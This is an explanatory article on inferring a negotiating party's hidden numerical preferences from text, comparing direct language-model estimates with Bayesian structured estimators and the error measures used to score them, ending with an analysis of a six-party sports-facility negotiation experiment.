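# Can language models infer another party's numerical preferences from text? Direct estimates compared with structured estimators

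## What it means to infer a score function from text

A score function, which economists call a utility function, assigns each option in a decision a number for how much a party values it. These numbers give both the party's order of preference and the rate at which it would trade one thing for another. A buyer who values early delivery at 30 points and a long warranty at 20 will give up the warranty to get early delivery, but will want compensation worth at least 10 points to do the reverse.

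Parties rarely disclose the numbers in their score functions. A negotiator who reveals them risks being exploited, and most people have never written theirs down. An outsider has a record of messages, offers, and choices from a menu. Inferring a score function means working back from that record to the numbers that would explain it. The counterpart is the party whose numbers are hidden.

Large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it, can read such records fluently. In an experiment, researchers assign the counterpart's scores themselves, so they can check a model's estimates against the right answer. They can measure how close the estimates come when they simply ask the model for the scores, and whether adding an explicit statistical procedure around the model brings them closer.

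### A party with hidden scores

Suppose a party negotiates over two issues, A and B, with three options each. It scores the options of issue A at 60, 30 and 0, and those of issue B at 40, 10 and 0. A deal picks one option per issue, and the party's utility for the deal is the sum of the two scores. This is additive utility. There are nine possible deals:

| | B1 (40) | B2 (10) | B3 (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
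| **A1 (60)** | 100 | 70 | 60 |
| **A2 (30)** | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| **A3 (0)** | 40 | 10 | 0 |

An issue's weight is the share of total utility that depends on it, which is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B in this example. Dividing an issue's scores by its highest score gives the shape of the preference within that issue, which negotiation researchers call the evaluation function. Its values are 1, 0.5 and 0 for A, and 1, 0.25 and 0 for B. Multiplying these values by the issue's weight gives the original scores as fractions of 100.

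The orders alone (A matters more than B, and option 1 beats option 2, which beats option 3) don't determine how the party ranks A1 with B2 against A2 with B1. The party is indifferent because each deal is worth 70 points to it. If it scored B2 at 20 instead of 10, the orders would stay the same, but it would prefer the first deal, 80 points to 70.

No amount of evidence about deals can fully determine the scores of individual options. Adding 10 points to every option of A and subtracting 10 from every option of B leaves all nine totals unchanged. Experimenters therefore have to fix a zero point for each issue, usually by giving its worst option a score of 0. Treating scores as additive also assumes that the value of one option doesn't depend on another. This assumption fails for a party that wants a night shift only if the deal also includes a night bus.

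### What an estimator can see

A party's statements are the richest evidence of its preferences, but also the least reliable. A party may say that funding matters most to it, or that it prefers one option to another, but people rarely say by how much, and negotiators bluff. In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) classify each statement by its target (an issue, an option, or a comparison between two issues or two options) and by whether the speaker prefers or opposes it. They assume that speakers are broadly truthful.

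An offer proposes a complete deal, so it gives evidence about every issue at once. But it reflects both what the party wants and what it thinks it can get, and separating the two requires some theory of how parties concede. A choice is easier to interpret when all the options are visible. If a traveller picks one of three flights, then, barring a mistake, that flight scores at least as high for them as the other two.

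When an estimator can ask questions, it can choose what its evidence will be about. In a film-recommendation task in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), a program estimates eight hidden weights from a user's answers to pairwise questions, choosing questions by how much information it expects from the answer.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that one formalism covers nearly all of this. They treat every piece of behaviour as a choice from a set of alternatives, even when nobody lists the set. A person who switches a robot off could have left it running. By the same reasoning, a negotiator who proposes one deal passed over all the others, and a speaker who stresses funding could have stressed something else. The estimator then infers which scores would have made that choice sensible. They acknowledge that an unlisted set has to be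 guessed, and that a wrong guess makes the inference worse.

### Two routes from the record to the numbers

In the direct approach, someone gives a language model the record and the list of issues and options, then asks for the counterpart's scores. Konishi and colleagues include this among the methods they compare. In *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models*, Kuru, Doğru and colleagues (2025) make the same kind of request, giving LLMs histories of offers as evidence, and report that the models outperformed classical estimators in some cases.

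A direct estimate can take any values, such as 40, 10, 0 for issue B, and can draw on the model's background knowledge, for instance that labour unions tend to care about hiring rules. However, the reader cannot see how a given sentence changed a given number, and the procedure does not require the estimate after the tenth message to follow from the estimate after the ninth.

A structured estimator is an explicit statistical procedure. It starts from a hypothesis space, a list of the preference profiles it is prepared to consider, and gives each a prior probability. For every new piece of evidence it computes a likelihood: how probable that evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule then combines the two:

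posterior of a hypothesis = (prior × likelihood) ÷ (sum of prior × likelihood over all hypotheses)

The posterior serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence. The estimator can give an option a single score by averaging its scores under all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

None of this requires a language model, but when the evidence is text, something has to turn sentences into likelihoods. A structured estimator that uses an LLM for this step is a structured layer. Structured layers differ in how much of the step the LLM performs. In the method of Konishi and colleagues, the LLM only extracts a signal, such as "prefers issue A", and a fixed formula supplies the likelihood. In Cui and Lin's (2026) *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, the LLM itself scores how well a dialogue fits each of six candidate orders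 of priority, and only the updating is left to arithmetic. Cui and Lin treat these scores as measures of compatibility and do not claim that they are calibrated probabilities of the words.

The two routes can also be combined. Cui and Lin then train a second language model to output the posterior that their structured system computes, and *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* does something similar with estimated weights. The trained model's output has the form of a direct estimate, but the model was trained on the output of a structured estimator.

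Either way, the test has to check the estimated numbers themselves, because good decisions are weak evidence of good estimates. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) makes the general point that many different beliefs lead to the same best action, so a model can act like a Bayesian reasoner without having a Bayesian reasoner's beliefs. In the example above, any score function with A1 and B1 at the top gives the same favourite deal, whether the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 or 0.1 and 0.9.

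### One update by hand

An estimator might have two hypotheses about the example party, each with a prior of 0.5. The first, which is correct, is that issues A and B have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The second is that the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The party then says something that amounts to "issue A matters".

Konishi and colleagues calculate the probability of that remark under each hypothesis using a rule that dates back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce in 1959. Under this rule, the probability of picking an item equals its value divided by the total value of everything on offer. Applied to speech, it implies that the probability of a party singling out an issue equals that issue's weight. The likelihood of the remark is therefore 0.6 under the first hypothesis and 0.2 under the second.

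Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.40, gives posteriors of 0.75 and 0.25. The averaged estimate of issue A's weight rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

If the party repeats the remark, the same arithmetic moves the posteriors to 0.9 and 0.1. This is correct only if the second remark is new evidence. If the party is repeating itself for emphasis, the estimator will update too much unless the likelihood accounts for repetition.

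The hypothesis space also caps the estimated weight of issue A at 0.6, the highest value in any hypothesis on the list, however often the party stresses that issue. If the true weight were 0.9, the estimator would end up placing nearly all its probability on 0.6. This mismatch between the estimator's assumptions and the party is called misspecification, and it cannot be detected from the posterior's confidence.

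### Noisy choices

Luce's rule works for weights, which are positive. It works badly for raw scores, since an option with a score of 0 would have no chance at all of being picked. One slip by the counterpart would then drive the true hypothesis to a posterior of zero, from which Bayes' rule can never bring it back. The usual remedy, as Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, set out, is to let an option's value in Luce's rule be the exponential of its score. With a parameter β for how reliably the party picks what it prefers, this gives the softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

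P(option) = exp(β × its score) ÷ (sum of exp(β × score) over all options on the menu)

Suppose the example party must choose between A1 with B3, worth 60, and A3 with B1, worth 40. At β = 0 it picks at random. At β = 0.05 it picks the better deal 73% of the time, and at β = 0.2 about 98% of the time. In the limit as β goes to infinity, the party always picks the best option, so each choice rules out every score function that gives another available option a higher score.

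The formula depends only on the product of β and the score gap, so doubling all the scores and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. Pitis (2026) concludes in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that choices alone can determine this product but not the two factors separately. An estimator that reports scores from 0 to 100 must therefore get that scale from something other than the choices.

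Softmax also implies that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. Pitis proves that with three or more options, softmax is the only rule under which those odds depend only on the difference between the two scores and higher-scoring options are always more likely to be chosen. With just two options, many other rules meet the same conditions, so there is less reason to assume softmax in an estimator that learns from pairwise questions.

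People do not always choose as softmax predicts, and the standard example involves near-duplicate options. Bobu and colleagues showed participants a grid with one good route to the left of an obstacle and an equally good one to the right, and 47.5% went left. Other participants saw two more routes on the right, much like the first. Softmax treats these as separate options, so it predicted that only 23% would go left, but 41% did. An estimator based on softmax would therefore considerably overestimate how much people like the left route. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the broader objection that random noise around the best choice cannot account for all the ways people choose badly. Some of their errors are systematic, and no value of β captures those.

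### From bids to sentences

Structured estimators initially worked from numbers alone. Before Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), work on automated negotiation had mostly tried to learn one thing about an opponent, such as its issue weights or the worst deal it would accept. Their paper, *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, tried to learn both the weights and the evaluation functions from the opponent's bids alone, within a single negotiation. This provides little data, because a negotiation typically lasts 5 to 30 moves.

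They made the problem tractable by restricting the hypotheses. Each hypothesis about the weights is a ranking of the n issues, in which the issue of rank r (counting up from the least important) gets a weight of 2r/(n(n+1)). Within an issue, preferences may rise linearly, fall linearly, or rise to a peak and then fall.

For the example party, the closest hypothesis has weights of 0.67 and 0.33 and scores of 67, 33, 0 and 33, 17, 0. Averaging over hypotheses corrects part of the error, since posteriors of 0.8 and 0.2 on the two rankings give weights of exactly 0.6 and 0.4. It cannot correct the scores for issue B, because the party gives B2 a quarter of the top value. With three options, every permitted shape gives the middle option at least half the top value, and so does any average of those shapes.

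Hindriks and Tykhonov calculate the likelihood of a bid by assuming that the opponent opens with its best deal and then concedes steadily, so that its bid in round t should be worth about 1 − 0.05t to it. The likelihood under each hypothesis follows a bell curve of width σ centred on this target, so a hypothesis gains probability when it gives the bid a value close to the target. Suppose the example party proposes A1 with B3 in round 6, when the target is 0.7. The bid is worth 0.6 under weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.2 under weights of 0.2 and 0.8. With equal priors and σ = 0.25, the posteriors are 0.87 and 0.13. A smaller σ speeds up learning, but it also produces wrong estimates sooner if the opponent does not concede at the assumed rate.

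The number of hypotheses grows very quickly with the number of issues, so for large negotiations Hindriks and Tykhonov update each issue's weight and shape separately, which makes the estimates somewhat less accurate. They judged the method by the deals it reached. In a four-issue negotiation with 810,000 possible outcomes, their agent reached a deal worth 0.83 to itself and 0.76 to the other side. An agent that conceded without modeling its opponent reached a deal worth 0.64 and 0.56, respectively. The better deal suggests that the estimates were useful but doesn't show how accurate they were, and Hindriks and Tykhonov left the comparison of learned and true preferences to future work.

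*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) studies how to infer preferences from sentences. In its game, a user has eight weights over flight features, such as airline, price and number of stops, that are hidden from the assistant. The user tells the assistant in free text which of three flights to book, and the assistant has to learn the weights well enough to book from new sets of flights without help. Pairs of crowdworkers played 813 games and produced 2,568 utterances.

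Their estimator uses two kinds of evidence from a request: which flight the user wants and how the user describes it. If a user asks for "the JetBlue flight" and that flight is also the expensive one, the choice alone would suggest that the user likes both JetBlue and high prices. The wording suggests that the user cares about the airline, and leaves open whether they like high prices. The estimator therefore models the speaker as partly trying to get the right flight booked now and partly describing lasting preferences. It then applies Bayes' rule to this model to infer a posterior over the weights from the user's words.

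Lin and colleagues scored the estimated weights by how often they picked the truly best flight from new sets of three, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. The full model reached 59.1%. A version that used only the flight the words referred to got 52.8%, and one that used only the description of preferences got 57.8%. Knowing three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the rest would give 60.2%. The 91 test games were the ones in which the human players had communicated best, so the preferences of less articulate users would probably have been harder to infer.

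An appendix to the paper reports an early version of the comparison between direct and structured estimation. It tests two variants that map the text straight to the weights, without calculating what a speaker with those weights would say. These reached 53.6% and 52.7%. Neither variant uses the flights on offer, so the fair comparison is with the description-only model, which reached 57.8%. By that comparison, the speaker model adds four to five points. The language model in all of these systems was BERT, a small text encoder from 2018 that had to be fine-tuned on the game's data. A direct estimate from a current model requires only a plain request for eight numbers, which BERT could not have answered.

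## How estimates are scored against the true values

The percentages from Lin and colleagues show how often the estimated weights led to the right flight. Other experimenters measure the gap between estimated and true scores, check whether the estimate ranks deals correctly, or grade the probabilities that an estimator assigns to its hypotheses. Which of two estimates is better can depend on the measure used.

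Four estimates of the example party's scores illustrate how estimates are compared with the true values. The party's true scores are 60, 30 and 0 on issue A, and 40, 10 and 0 on issue B.

- The halved estimate is 30, 15, 0 and 20, 5, 0. Every proportion is right, but every score is half its true size.
- The tilted estimate is 45, 30, 0 and 55, 10, 0. It wrongly makes issue B the more important one.
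- The levelled estimate is 52, 26, 0 and 48, 22, 0. It makes the two issues nearly equal.
- The flat estimate gives every option 23.3, the average of the six true scores, so it contains nothing about what the party prefers.

### Errors in the scores

The mean squared error (MSE) on option scores is

MSE = (sum of (estimated score − true score)² over all options) ÷ (number of options)

The halved estimate misses the six scores by 30, 15, 0, 20, 5 and 0. The squared errors add up to 1,550, so the MSE is about 258. The tilted estimate misses two scores by 15 each, for an MSE of 75. The levelled estimate has an MSE of 48 and the flat one about 489.

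Squaring the errors gives large misses more weight, so one miss of 30 points adds as much to the mean squared error (MSE) as nine misses of 10. The MSE is also in squared points, so the typical miss is its square root, or about 16 points for an MSE of 258. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents built on LLMs, avoids both effects when it grades estimates of a counterpart's reservation value, the worst price the counterpart would accept. It divides the absolute error by the range of possible prices, so a score of 0.1 always means a miss of a tenth of the range.

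An estimator can lower its MSE by hedging, even when the hedged answer fails to show which issue matters more. In the update worked by hand earlier, the estimator assigned a probability of 75% to issue A having a weight of 0.6 and 25% to it having a weight of 0.2. If those probabilities are right, reporting the average, 0.5, gives an expected squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.04 for reporting the likelier value, 0.6. But a weight of 0.5 makes the issues equally important, which is false under both hypotheses.

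Errors on options also differ from errors on deals. Moving 10 points from every option of issue B to every option of issue A changes no deal's value, but it gives an otherwise perfect estimate an MSE of 100 unless each issue's worst option is fixed at 0. Kuru and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring whole deals, using the root mean squared error (RMSE) over all the deals that are possible:

RMSE = √[(sum of (estimated utility − true utility)² over all deals) ÷ (number of deals)]

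The tilted estimate misses four of the nine deals by 15 points each, so its RMSE is 10. The halved estimate has a much higher RMSE, 27.7, because errors in the same direction add up within a deal. For example, it puts A1B1 (the deal with A1 and B1) at 50 instead of 100. Although the halved estimate puts every deal in the right order, its RMSE is only slightly lower than the 29.8 of the flat estimate, which uses no information about the party.

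### Errors in the order

Rank correlations compare only the order of the deals. Spearman's version replaces each utility with its rank, gives tied deals the average of the ranks they share, and computes the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. Without ties, this reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of deals and d is the difference between a deal's true and estimated rank. Kendall's version looks at deals two at a time. A pair is concordant if the estimate orders it as the party does, and discordant if the estimate reverses it. The form that Kuru and colleagues use, tau-b, corrects for ties:

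τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) ÷ √[(all pairs − pairs tied in truth) × (all pairs − pairs tied in the estimate)]

Nine deals make 36 pairs. The tilted estimate reverses one of them, putting A1B3 at 45 and A3B1 at 55 when their true values are 60 and 40. It also ties A1B2 with A3B1 and separates two pairs that are truly tied. That leaves 32 concordant pairs and one discordant pair, so τ = 31 ÷ √(34 × 35), or 0.90. Spearman's correlation for the same estimate is 0.95, so values from the two measures are not directly comparable.

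| Estimate | MSE on options | RMSE over deals | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 258 | 27.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Tilted | 75 | 10.0 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Levelled | 48 | 6.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Flat | 489 | 29.8 | undefined | undefined |

The levelled estimate has a perfect rank correlation even though it values B2 at 22 points instead of 10. Anyone using it to compensate the party for accepting B3 instead of B2 would offer more than twice what was needed. Rank correlations also weight every deal equally, including deals that neither side would propose.

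Kuru and colleagues report both rank correlation and RMSE. They argue that exact utilities are hard to recover from a few offers, and that knowing which of two deals the counterpart prefers is often enough to make a decision. In one of their negotiation domains, the model with the highest rank correlation did not have the lowest RMSE.

Exact-order accuracy, a stricter measure, is the share of cases in which the estimator gets a whole order right, such as the order of importance of three issues. Swapping the two least important issues counts as a failure, just as reversing the whole list does, so Cui and Lin also report how often the top item is right and NDCG@3, a ranking score that gives partial credit and puts more weight on the top of the list. None of these three measures depends on the size of the weights. In the example, an estimate of 0.99 and 0.01 for the two issues would pass the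 exact-order test, while the tilted estimate of 0.45 and 0.55 would fail.

### Errors in predicted choices

An experimenter can also present menus of options and count how often the estimate picks the party's true favourite:

choice accuracy = (menus on which the estimate's top option is the true favourite) ÷ (all menus)

The result depends heavily on which menus are used. On a menu of all nine deals, the halved, tilted and levelled estimates all correctly pick A1B1. The party has a preference on 34 of the two-deal menus. The tilted estimate gives the wrong choice on one of these and no choice on another. The same estimate would score much lower on a test made up mostly of close calls.

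*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes an error that such a test can miss. Reward functions are the score functions of programs that learn to act by trial and error. Suppose a program has correctly learned which of three states its user likes best, but has the other two in the wrong order. It will behave perfectly until the best state becomes unreachable, and then it will head for the one the user likes least.

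They also object to judging an estimate by the results of an agent that acts on it, because the agent may have a correct estimate and still plan badly. The same ambiguity affects the deals that Hindriks and Tykhonov used to judge their method.

Unlike choice accuracy, regret measures how much value a wrong choice loses. It is the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the option chosen. On a menu of A1B3 and A3B1, choosing by the tilted estimate would mean picking A3B1, with a regret of 20 points.

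### Why choices leave the scale open

Multiplying all of a party's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change which deals it prefers. Its choices therefore cannot reveal either change, whatever deals it is offered. *Estimability in the Multinomial Probit Model* (Bunch, 1991) states that in statistical models of choice, observed choices give information only about differences in utility and cannot determine its scale.

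How much else a party's choices reveal about its utility depends on the kind of choice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works this out for unlimited data. Error-free comparisons reveal only an order, while choices between lotteries determine the utility up to a positive rescaling and a shift. For instance, the example party would be indifferent between A2B2 for certain and a lottery with a 40% chance of A1B1 and a 60% chance of A3B3, since both are worth 40 points to it. Under the levelled estimate, the chance of A1B1 would have to be 48%, so choices between lotteries can reveal an error that doesn't change the order of the deals.

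Noisy choices can also be more informative than perfect ones. Under the softmax rule, how often a party makes mistakes shows how far apart its scores for two options are. At β = 0.05, the levelled estimate implies that the party picks A1B3 over A3B1 55% of the time, while the true scores imply 73%. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends on the mistakes following the assumed pattern exactly. When β is unknown, the choices also don't determine the scale of the scores, for the reason Pitis gives.

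*Utility Theory and Decision Theory* (Fishburn, 2018) explains that, under suitable conditions, the order alone determines an additive utility up to a positive rescaling and a shift. Nine deals are too few for that, since the levelled estimate ranks them exactly as the party does, yet its scores are not a rescaled copy of the party's.

An error measure on raw scores therefore depends on whether the estimate has both the right proportions and the right scale, and errors in scale can outweigh errors in proportion. An estimate that triples every score of the example party keeps the proportions right but has an MSE of 4,133. One that multiplies every score by −0.1, which reverses all the party's preferences, has an MSE of only 1,250. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses the general version of this example to reject raw distance as a measure for reward functions.

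Sometimes the estimator does know the scale. Kuru and colleagues' prompt, for example, requires the issue weights to add up to 1 and the value of each option within an issue to lie between 0 and 1. If one estimator has such information and another does not, comparing their raw errors is unfair to the second. One remedy is to rescale each estimate before scoring it, so that the best deal is worth 100 and the worst 0. The MSE of the halved estimate then falls from 258 to 0, while that of the tilted estimate stays at 75.

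Another remedy is to use a measure that ignores scale from the start. Gleave and colleagues use the Pearson distance, which they calculate from the ordinary correlation r between two sets of values:

Pearson distance = √[(1 − r) ÷ 2]

This distance runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for exact opposites. For the utilities of the nine deals, it is 0 for the halved estimate, 0.10 for the levelled one and 0.17 for the tilted one. Unlike a rank correlation, it reflects the levelled estimate's error about B2. EPIC, the full measure that Gleave and colleagues propose, first removes differences in reward that cannot affect which behaviour is best over a sequence of steps. Two functions with different numbers can then be at distance zero. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) presents this as the purpose of such measures, because the two functions lead to the same best behaviour.

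### What an estimator would score without evidence

An estimator's MSE shows whether it learned anything from the record only when compared with an uninformed reference, the error of an estimator that ignores the evidence. For MSE, the reference is the flat estimate's 489. No other constant estimate does better; giving every option 0 yields 1,033, and giving every option 50 yields 1,200. The tilted estimate's MSE of 75 is about 85% lower than the reference, and the halved estimate's 258 is about 47% lower.

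The reference, the MSE of a constant guess, has to be computed separately for each party. A party that cares a lot about one option and little about the rest has widely spread scores, so a constant guess fits them badly and an MSE of 159 might be a good result. The same MSE could be worse than a constant guess for a party whose scores are close together. Konishi and colleagues report MSEs for five counterparts without such a reference.

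A constant estimate may be too easy a baseline for a language model to beat, because a model given only the fact that the counterpart is a labour union can already make a reasonable guess at its preferences. Comparing the same model's estimates before and after it reads the dialogue would show how much the dialogue added.

Other measures have simpler reference points. Random orders have an average rank correlation of 0. Rank correlation is undefined for the flat estimate, which gives every deal the same value, so the formulas divide by zero. A random guess at the order of three items is exactly right one time in six and puts the right item first one time in three.

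### Errors in stated probabilities

Reducing a structured estimator's posterior to a single best guess throws away how sure the estimator was. The Brier score keeps that information. Cui and Lin apply it to the six possible orders of three items:

Brier score = (sum of (stated probability − outcome)² over the six orders) ÷ 6

The outcome is 1 for the true order and 0 for the other five. Lower scores are better. An estimator with no evidence gives each order a probability of 1/6. It misses by 5/6 on the true order and by 1/6 on each of the others, so its score is

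[(5/6)² + 5 × (1/6)²] ÷ 6 = (25/36 + 5/36) ÷ 6 = 5/36 ≈ 0.139

An estimator that always puts a probability of 1 on a single order scores 0 when it is right. When it is wrong, it misses by 1 on the order it chose and by 1 on the true order, so it scores 2 ÷ 6 = 1/3. If it is right a share p of the time, its average score is (1 − p)/3.

Setting this equal to 5/36 gives p = 7/12, so a fully confident guesser has to be right more than 58% of the time to beat equal probabilities, although random guessing is right only 17% of the time. A fully confident guesser that is right half the time scores 0.167, which is worse than the reference. If it instead put a probability of 0.5 on its favourite order and 0.1 on each of the others, and its errors were spread evenly over those others, it would score 0.117 with the same exact-order accuracy.

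This matters when a method produces probabilities indirectly. Cui and Lin asked one prompted model for five answers and counted how many gave each order, so five identical answers gave that order a probability of 1. When an agent states no beliefs, *TERMS-Bench* leaves the measure undefined instead of filling in a value.

Brier scores from different papers may use different formulas. *TERMS-Bench* scores guesses about whether a counterpart is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive, and multiplies the sum of squared errors by 1/2, whereas Cui and Lin divide it by the number of possibilities. With the factor of 1/2, equal probabilities over six possible orders would score 0.417 instead of 0.139. Dividing each score by a reference score calculated with the same formula removes this discrepancy.

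The Brier score also does not account for how close a wrong hypothesis is to the truth. The penalty for placing a given probability on a wrong order is the same whether that order swaps only the last two items or reverses the true order completely.

### Which measures predict good decisions

When an estimate is meant to guide action, the most useful measure is the one that best predicts how well the action will turn out. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues addressed this problem for negotiation in *Predicting the Performance of Opponent Models in Automated Negotiation* (2013), which Kuru and colleagues cite in support of rank correlation. A later survey by Baarslag's group, *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (2016), gives guidelines for choosing a performance measure to suit each type of opponent model.

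*STARC*, by Skalse and colleagues, tested how well more than 200 measures of the distance between reward functions track regret, the loss from acting on one function when the other is true. The test used 49,152 generated pairs of reward functions for small, random decision problems. The raw distance between the functions had a correlation of 0.304 with regret. Dividing each function by its overall size first raised the correlation to 0.618. EPIC reached 0.778, and the paper's own measure, which removes more of the differences that cannot affect behaviour, reached 0.856.

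Removing the scale doubled the correlation before any other correction, which is a good reason to distrust raw MSE when the estimator has not been given the scale. The problems in this test involved sequences of actions and no counterpart, so the exact figures may not apply to negotiation. The results also depended heavily on details of the calculation. With a different way of measuring size and distance, the correlation for EPIC's approach fell to 0.052.

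Researchers also disagree about what a small distance guarantees. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, provided that the comparison covers the situations the program will meet. Skalse and colleagues object that this limit depends on the overall size of the rewards, when it should depend on the difference between the best and worst results the program could achieve. If that difference is small, regret can stay within the limit and still equal most of that difference.

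A measure that covers more situations can include ones where the learned values are unreliable. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that EPIC has this problem because it evaluates learned rewards on cases unlike those they were trained on. An RMSE over all possible deals has the same problem because it includes many deals that nobody mentioned in the negotiation.

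## A six-party negotiation over a sports facility

In April 2026, Konishi and colleagues published the closest test of direct estimates against a structured estimator. In their experiment, six agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, negotiate over a new sports facility, and each has a secret table of scores. They estimated five of these tables in three ways: asking GPT-4.1 for the scores, running a Bayesian estimator on the offers alone, and running the same estimator on the offers together with GPT-4.1's reading of the messages.

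The average mean squared error was 163 for direct estimates, 189 for the structured estimator using offers alone, and 159 for the structured estimator using both offers and messages. Adding the messages made the estimator considerably more accurate, but only about as accurate as direct estimates. Yet when every agent used the structured layer, 62% of negotiations ended in a deal that met all six parties' minimums, compared with 32% when the agents used direct estimates and 37% when they used neither.

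### The game

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapted the game from a role-play exercise for teaching negotiation. A company called SportCo wants to build a harbour sports park. It has to reach a deal with the Department of Tourism, which would provide federal money, and with an environmental league, the local labour union, other cities in the region and the mayor. There are five issues to settle. Infrastructure and ecology have three options each, employment rules and funding have four each, and the compensation SportCo would pay to other cities has five, giving 720 possible deals.

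Each party's utility is the sum of its scores on the issues, with a maximum of 100 points. The table gives each party's highest possible score on each issue, which is also the issue's weight in per cent. It also gives the lowest total each party will accept in the version Konishi and colleagues used.

| Party | Infrastructure | Ecology | Employment | Funding | Compensation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
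| SportCo | 14 | 11 | 17 | 35 | 23 | 53 |
| Department of Tourism | 11 | 25 | 9 | 40 | 15 | 70 |
| Environmental League | 45 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Labour union | 20 | 0 | 42 | 30 | 8 | 50 |
| Other cities | 10 | 0 | 12 | 18 | 60 | 50 |
| Mayor | 14 | 12 | 24 | 40 | 10 | 55 |

Within an issue, scores usually rise or fall steadily from one end of the range to the other. The department is an exception on funding. It gives 10 points to $3 billion, 26 to $2 billion, 40 to $1 billion and 0 to no funding, because it wants a say in the project but wants to pay little for it.

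In the original game, each agent's prompt contains its own scores and minimum, with instructions to be open to compromise and not to reveal any numbers. The agent may still mention broad priorities. SportCo opens by proposing its preferred deal. Then, in each of 24 rounds, one agent either supports an earlier deal or proposes a new one, so every agent gets four turns. Each agent sees only the last six messages. At the end, SportCo names a final deal, and a script checks whether it meets every party's minimum.

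Abdelnabi and colleagues count a deal as passed if it satisfies five parties, including SportCo and the department, which both have a veto. Konishi and colleagues look at full agreement among all six parties, and they made it harder to reach by raising minimum scores. The cities' minimum went up from 31 to 50, for example, and the mayor's from 30 to 55. Checking all 720 deals against the score tables leaves three that satisfy everyone. All three have a mix of land and water facilities, the middle option on ecology, and compensation of $300 million. They differ only in employment and funding.

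### How the estimator combines offers and words

The structured layer starts from the rankings and shapes of Hindriks and Tykhonov. The five issues can be ranked in 120 ways, and each ranking assigns the weights 33%, 27%, 20%, 13% and 7% in a different order. Each issue has one shape for each option that could be its peak, so there are 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 720 combinations of shapes, the same as the number of deals. Combining these with the 120 rankings gives 86,400 complete profiles.

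An offer changes the probabilities of these profiles according to how well its value fits an assumed path of concessions:

P(offer | hypothesis) ∝ exp(−(offer's value under the hypothesis − value predicted for that round)² ÷ 2σ²)

The assumption that a party opens with its best deal and concedes steadily is doubtful here, because the game prompts agents to accommodate each other from the start. If an agent opens with a compromise, the estimator will treat that compromise as the agent's preferred deal.

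To interpret what the parties say, GPT-4.1 reads the chat history and the negotiation rules and lists each speaker's signals, each with a target and a stance. If the League says it cannot live with lasting damage to the dolphins, the signal would be that it opposes option 1 on ecology. If it says ecology is more important than infrastructure, the signal would be a comparison between those two issues. Luce's rule then turns each signal into a likelihood.

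The estimator multiplies everything together:

posterior ∝ prior × P(offer | hypothesis) × P(signals | hypothesis)

This is correct if the words and the offer are independent once the party's scores are known, but they probably aren't. Speakers in this game mostly use their messages to justify the deal they are proposing, and under the extraction prompt GPT-4.1 must pay particular attention to those justifications. It must also include signals that a speaker never stated but that it can infer from the whole history, and return at least one signal per agent. The same offer can therefore be counted twice, once as a bid and once as a signal GPT-4.1 inferred from that bid. The estimator would then become more confident than the evidence warrants.

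The method also assumes that speakers are truthful. This is reasonable in this version of the game, since the agents want a deal and may disclose their priorities. It would not hold in the variants where Abdelnabi and colleagues instruct one agent to sabotage the talks while appearing cooperative.

### Why the offers taught the estimator so little

Konishi and colleagues set σ, the width of the bell curve, to 1.0. If values run from 0 to 1, as they do for Hindriks and Tykhonov, this is so wide that a single offer provides little evidence. An offer's value and its predicted value can differ by at most 1, so one offer can shift the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of at most 1.65.

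In the earlier worked example, with σ at 0.25, a single offer raised the probability of the better hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.87. With σ at 1.0, the same offer would raise it to 0.53. An agent makes four offers in 24 rounds, and four such offers would raise it to 0.62.

The estimator gives words much more weight than offers. Under Luce's rule, a party that ranks ecology first is about five times as likely to single it out as a party that ranks it last, because the weights are 33% and 7%. The improvement from 189 to 159 is therefore a fair measure of what words added to this estimator, but it is little evidence of how much words add to offers in general. A smaller σ might have extracted more information from the offers, or it might have made the estimates worse, because the concession path fits these agents poorly.

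### The errors, party by party

Konishi and colleagues don't report an uninformed baseline, but one can be calculated from the score tables. Across the 19 options, the best constant guess is between 8 and 12 points for each of the five counterparts. If the reported errors are averages over these options, the constant guess has an MSE of 115 for the department, 264 for the League, 173 for the union, 258 for the cities and 123 for the mayor, with an average of 187.

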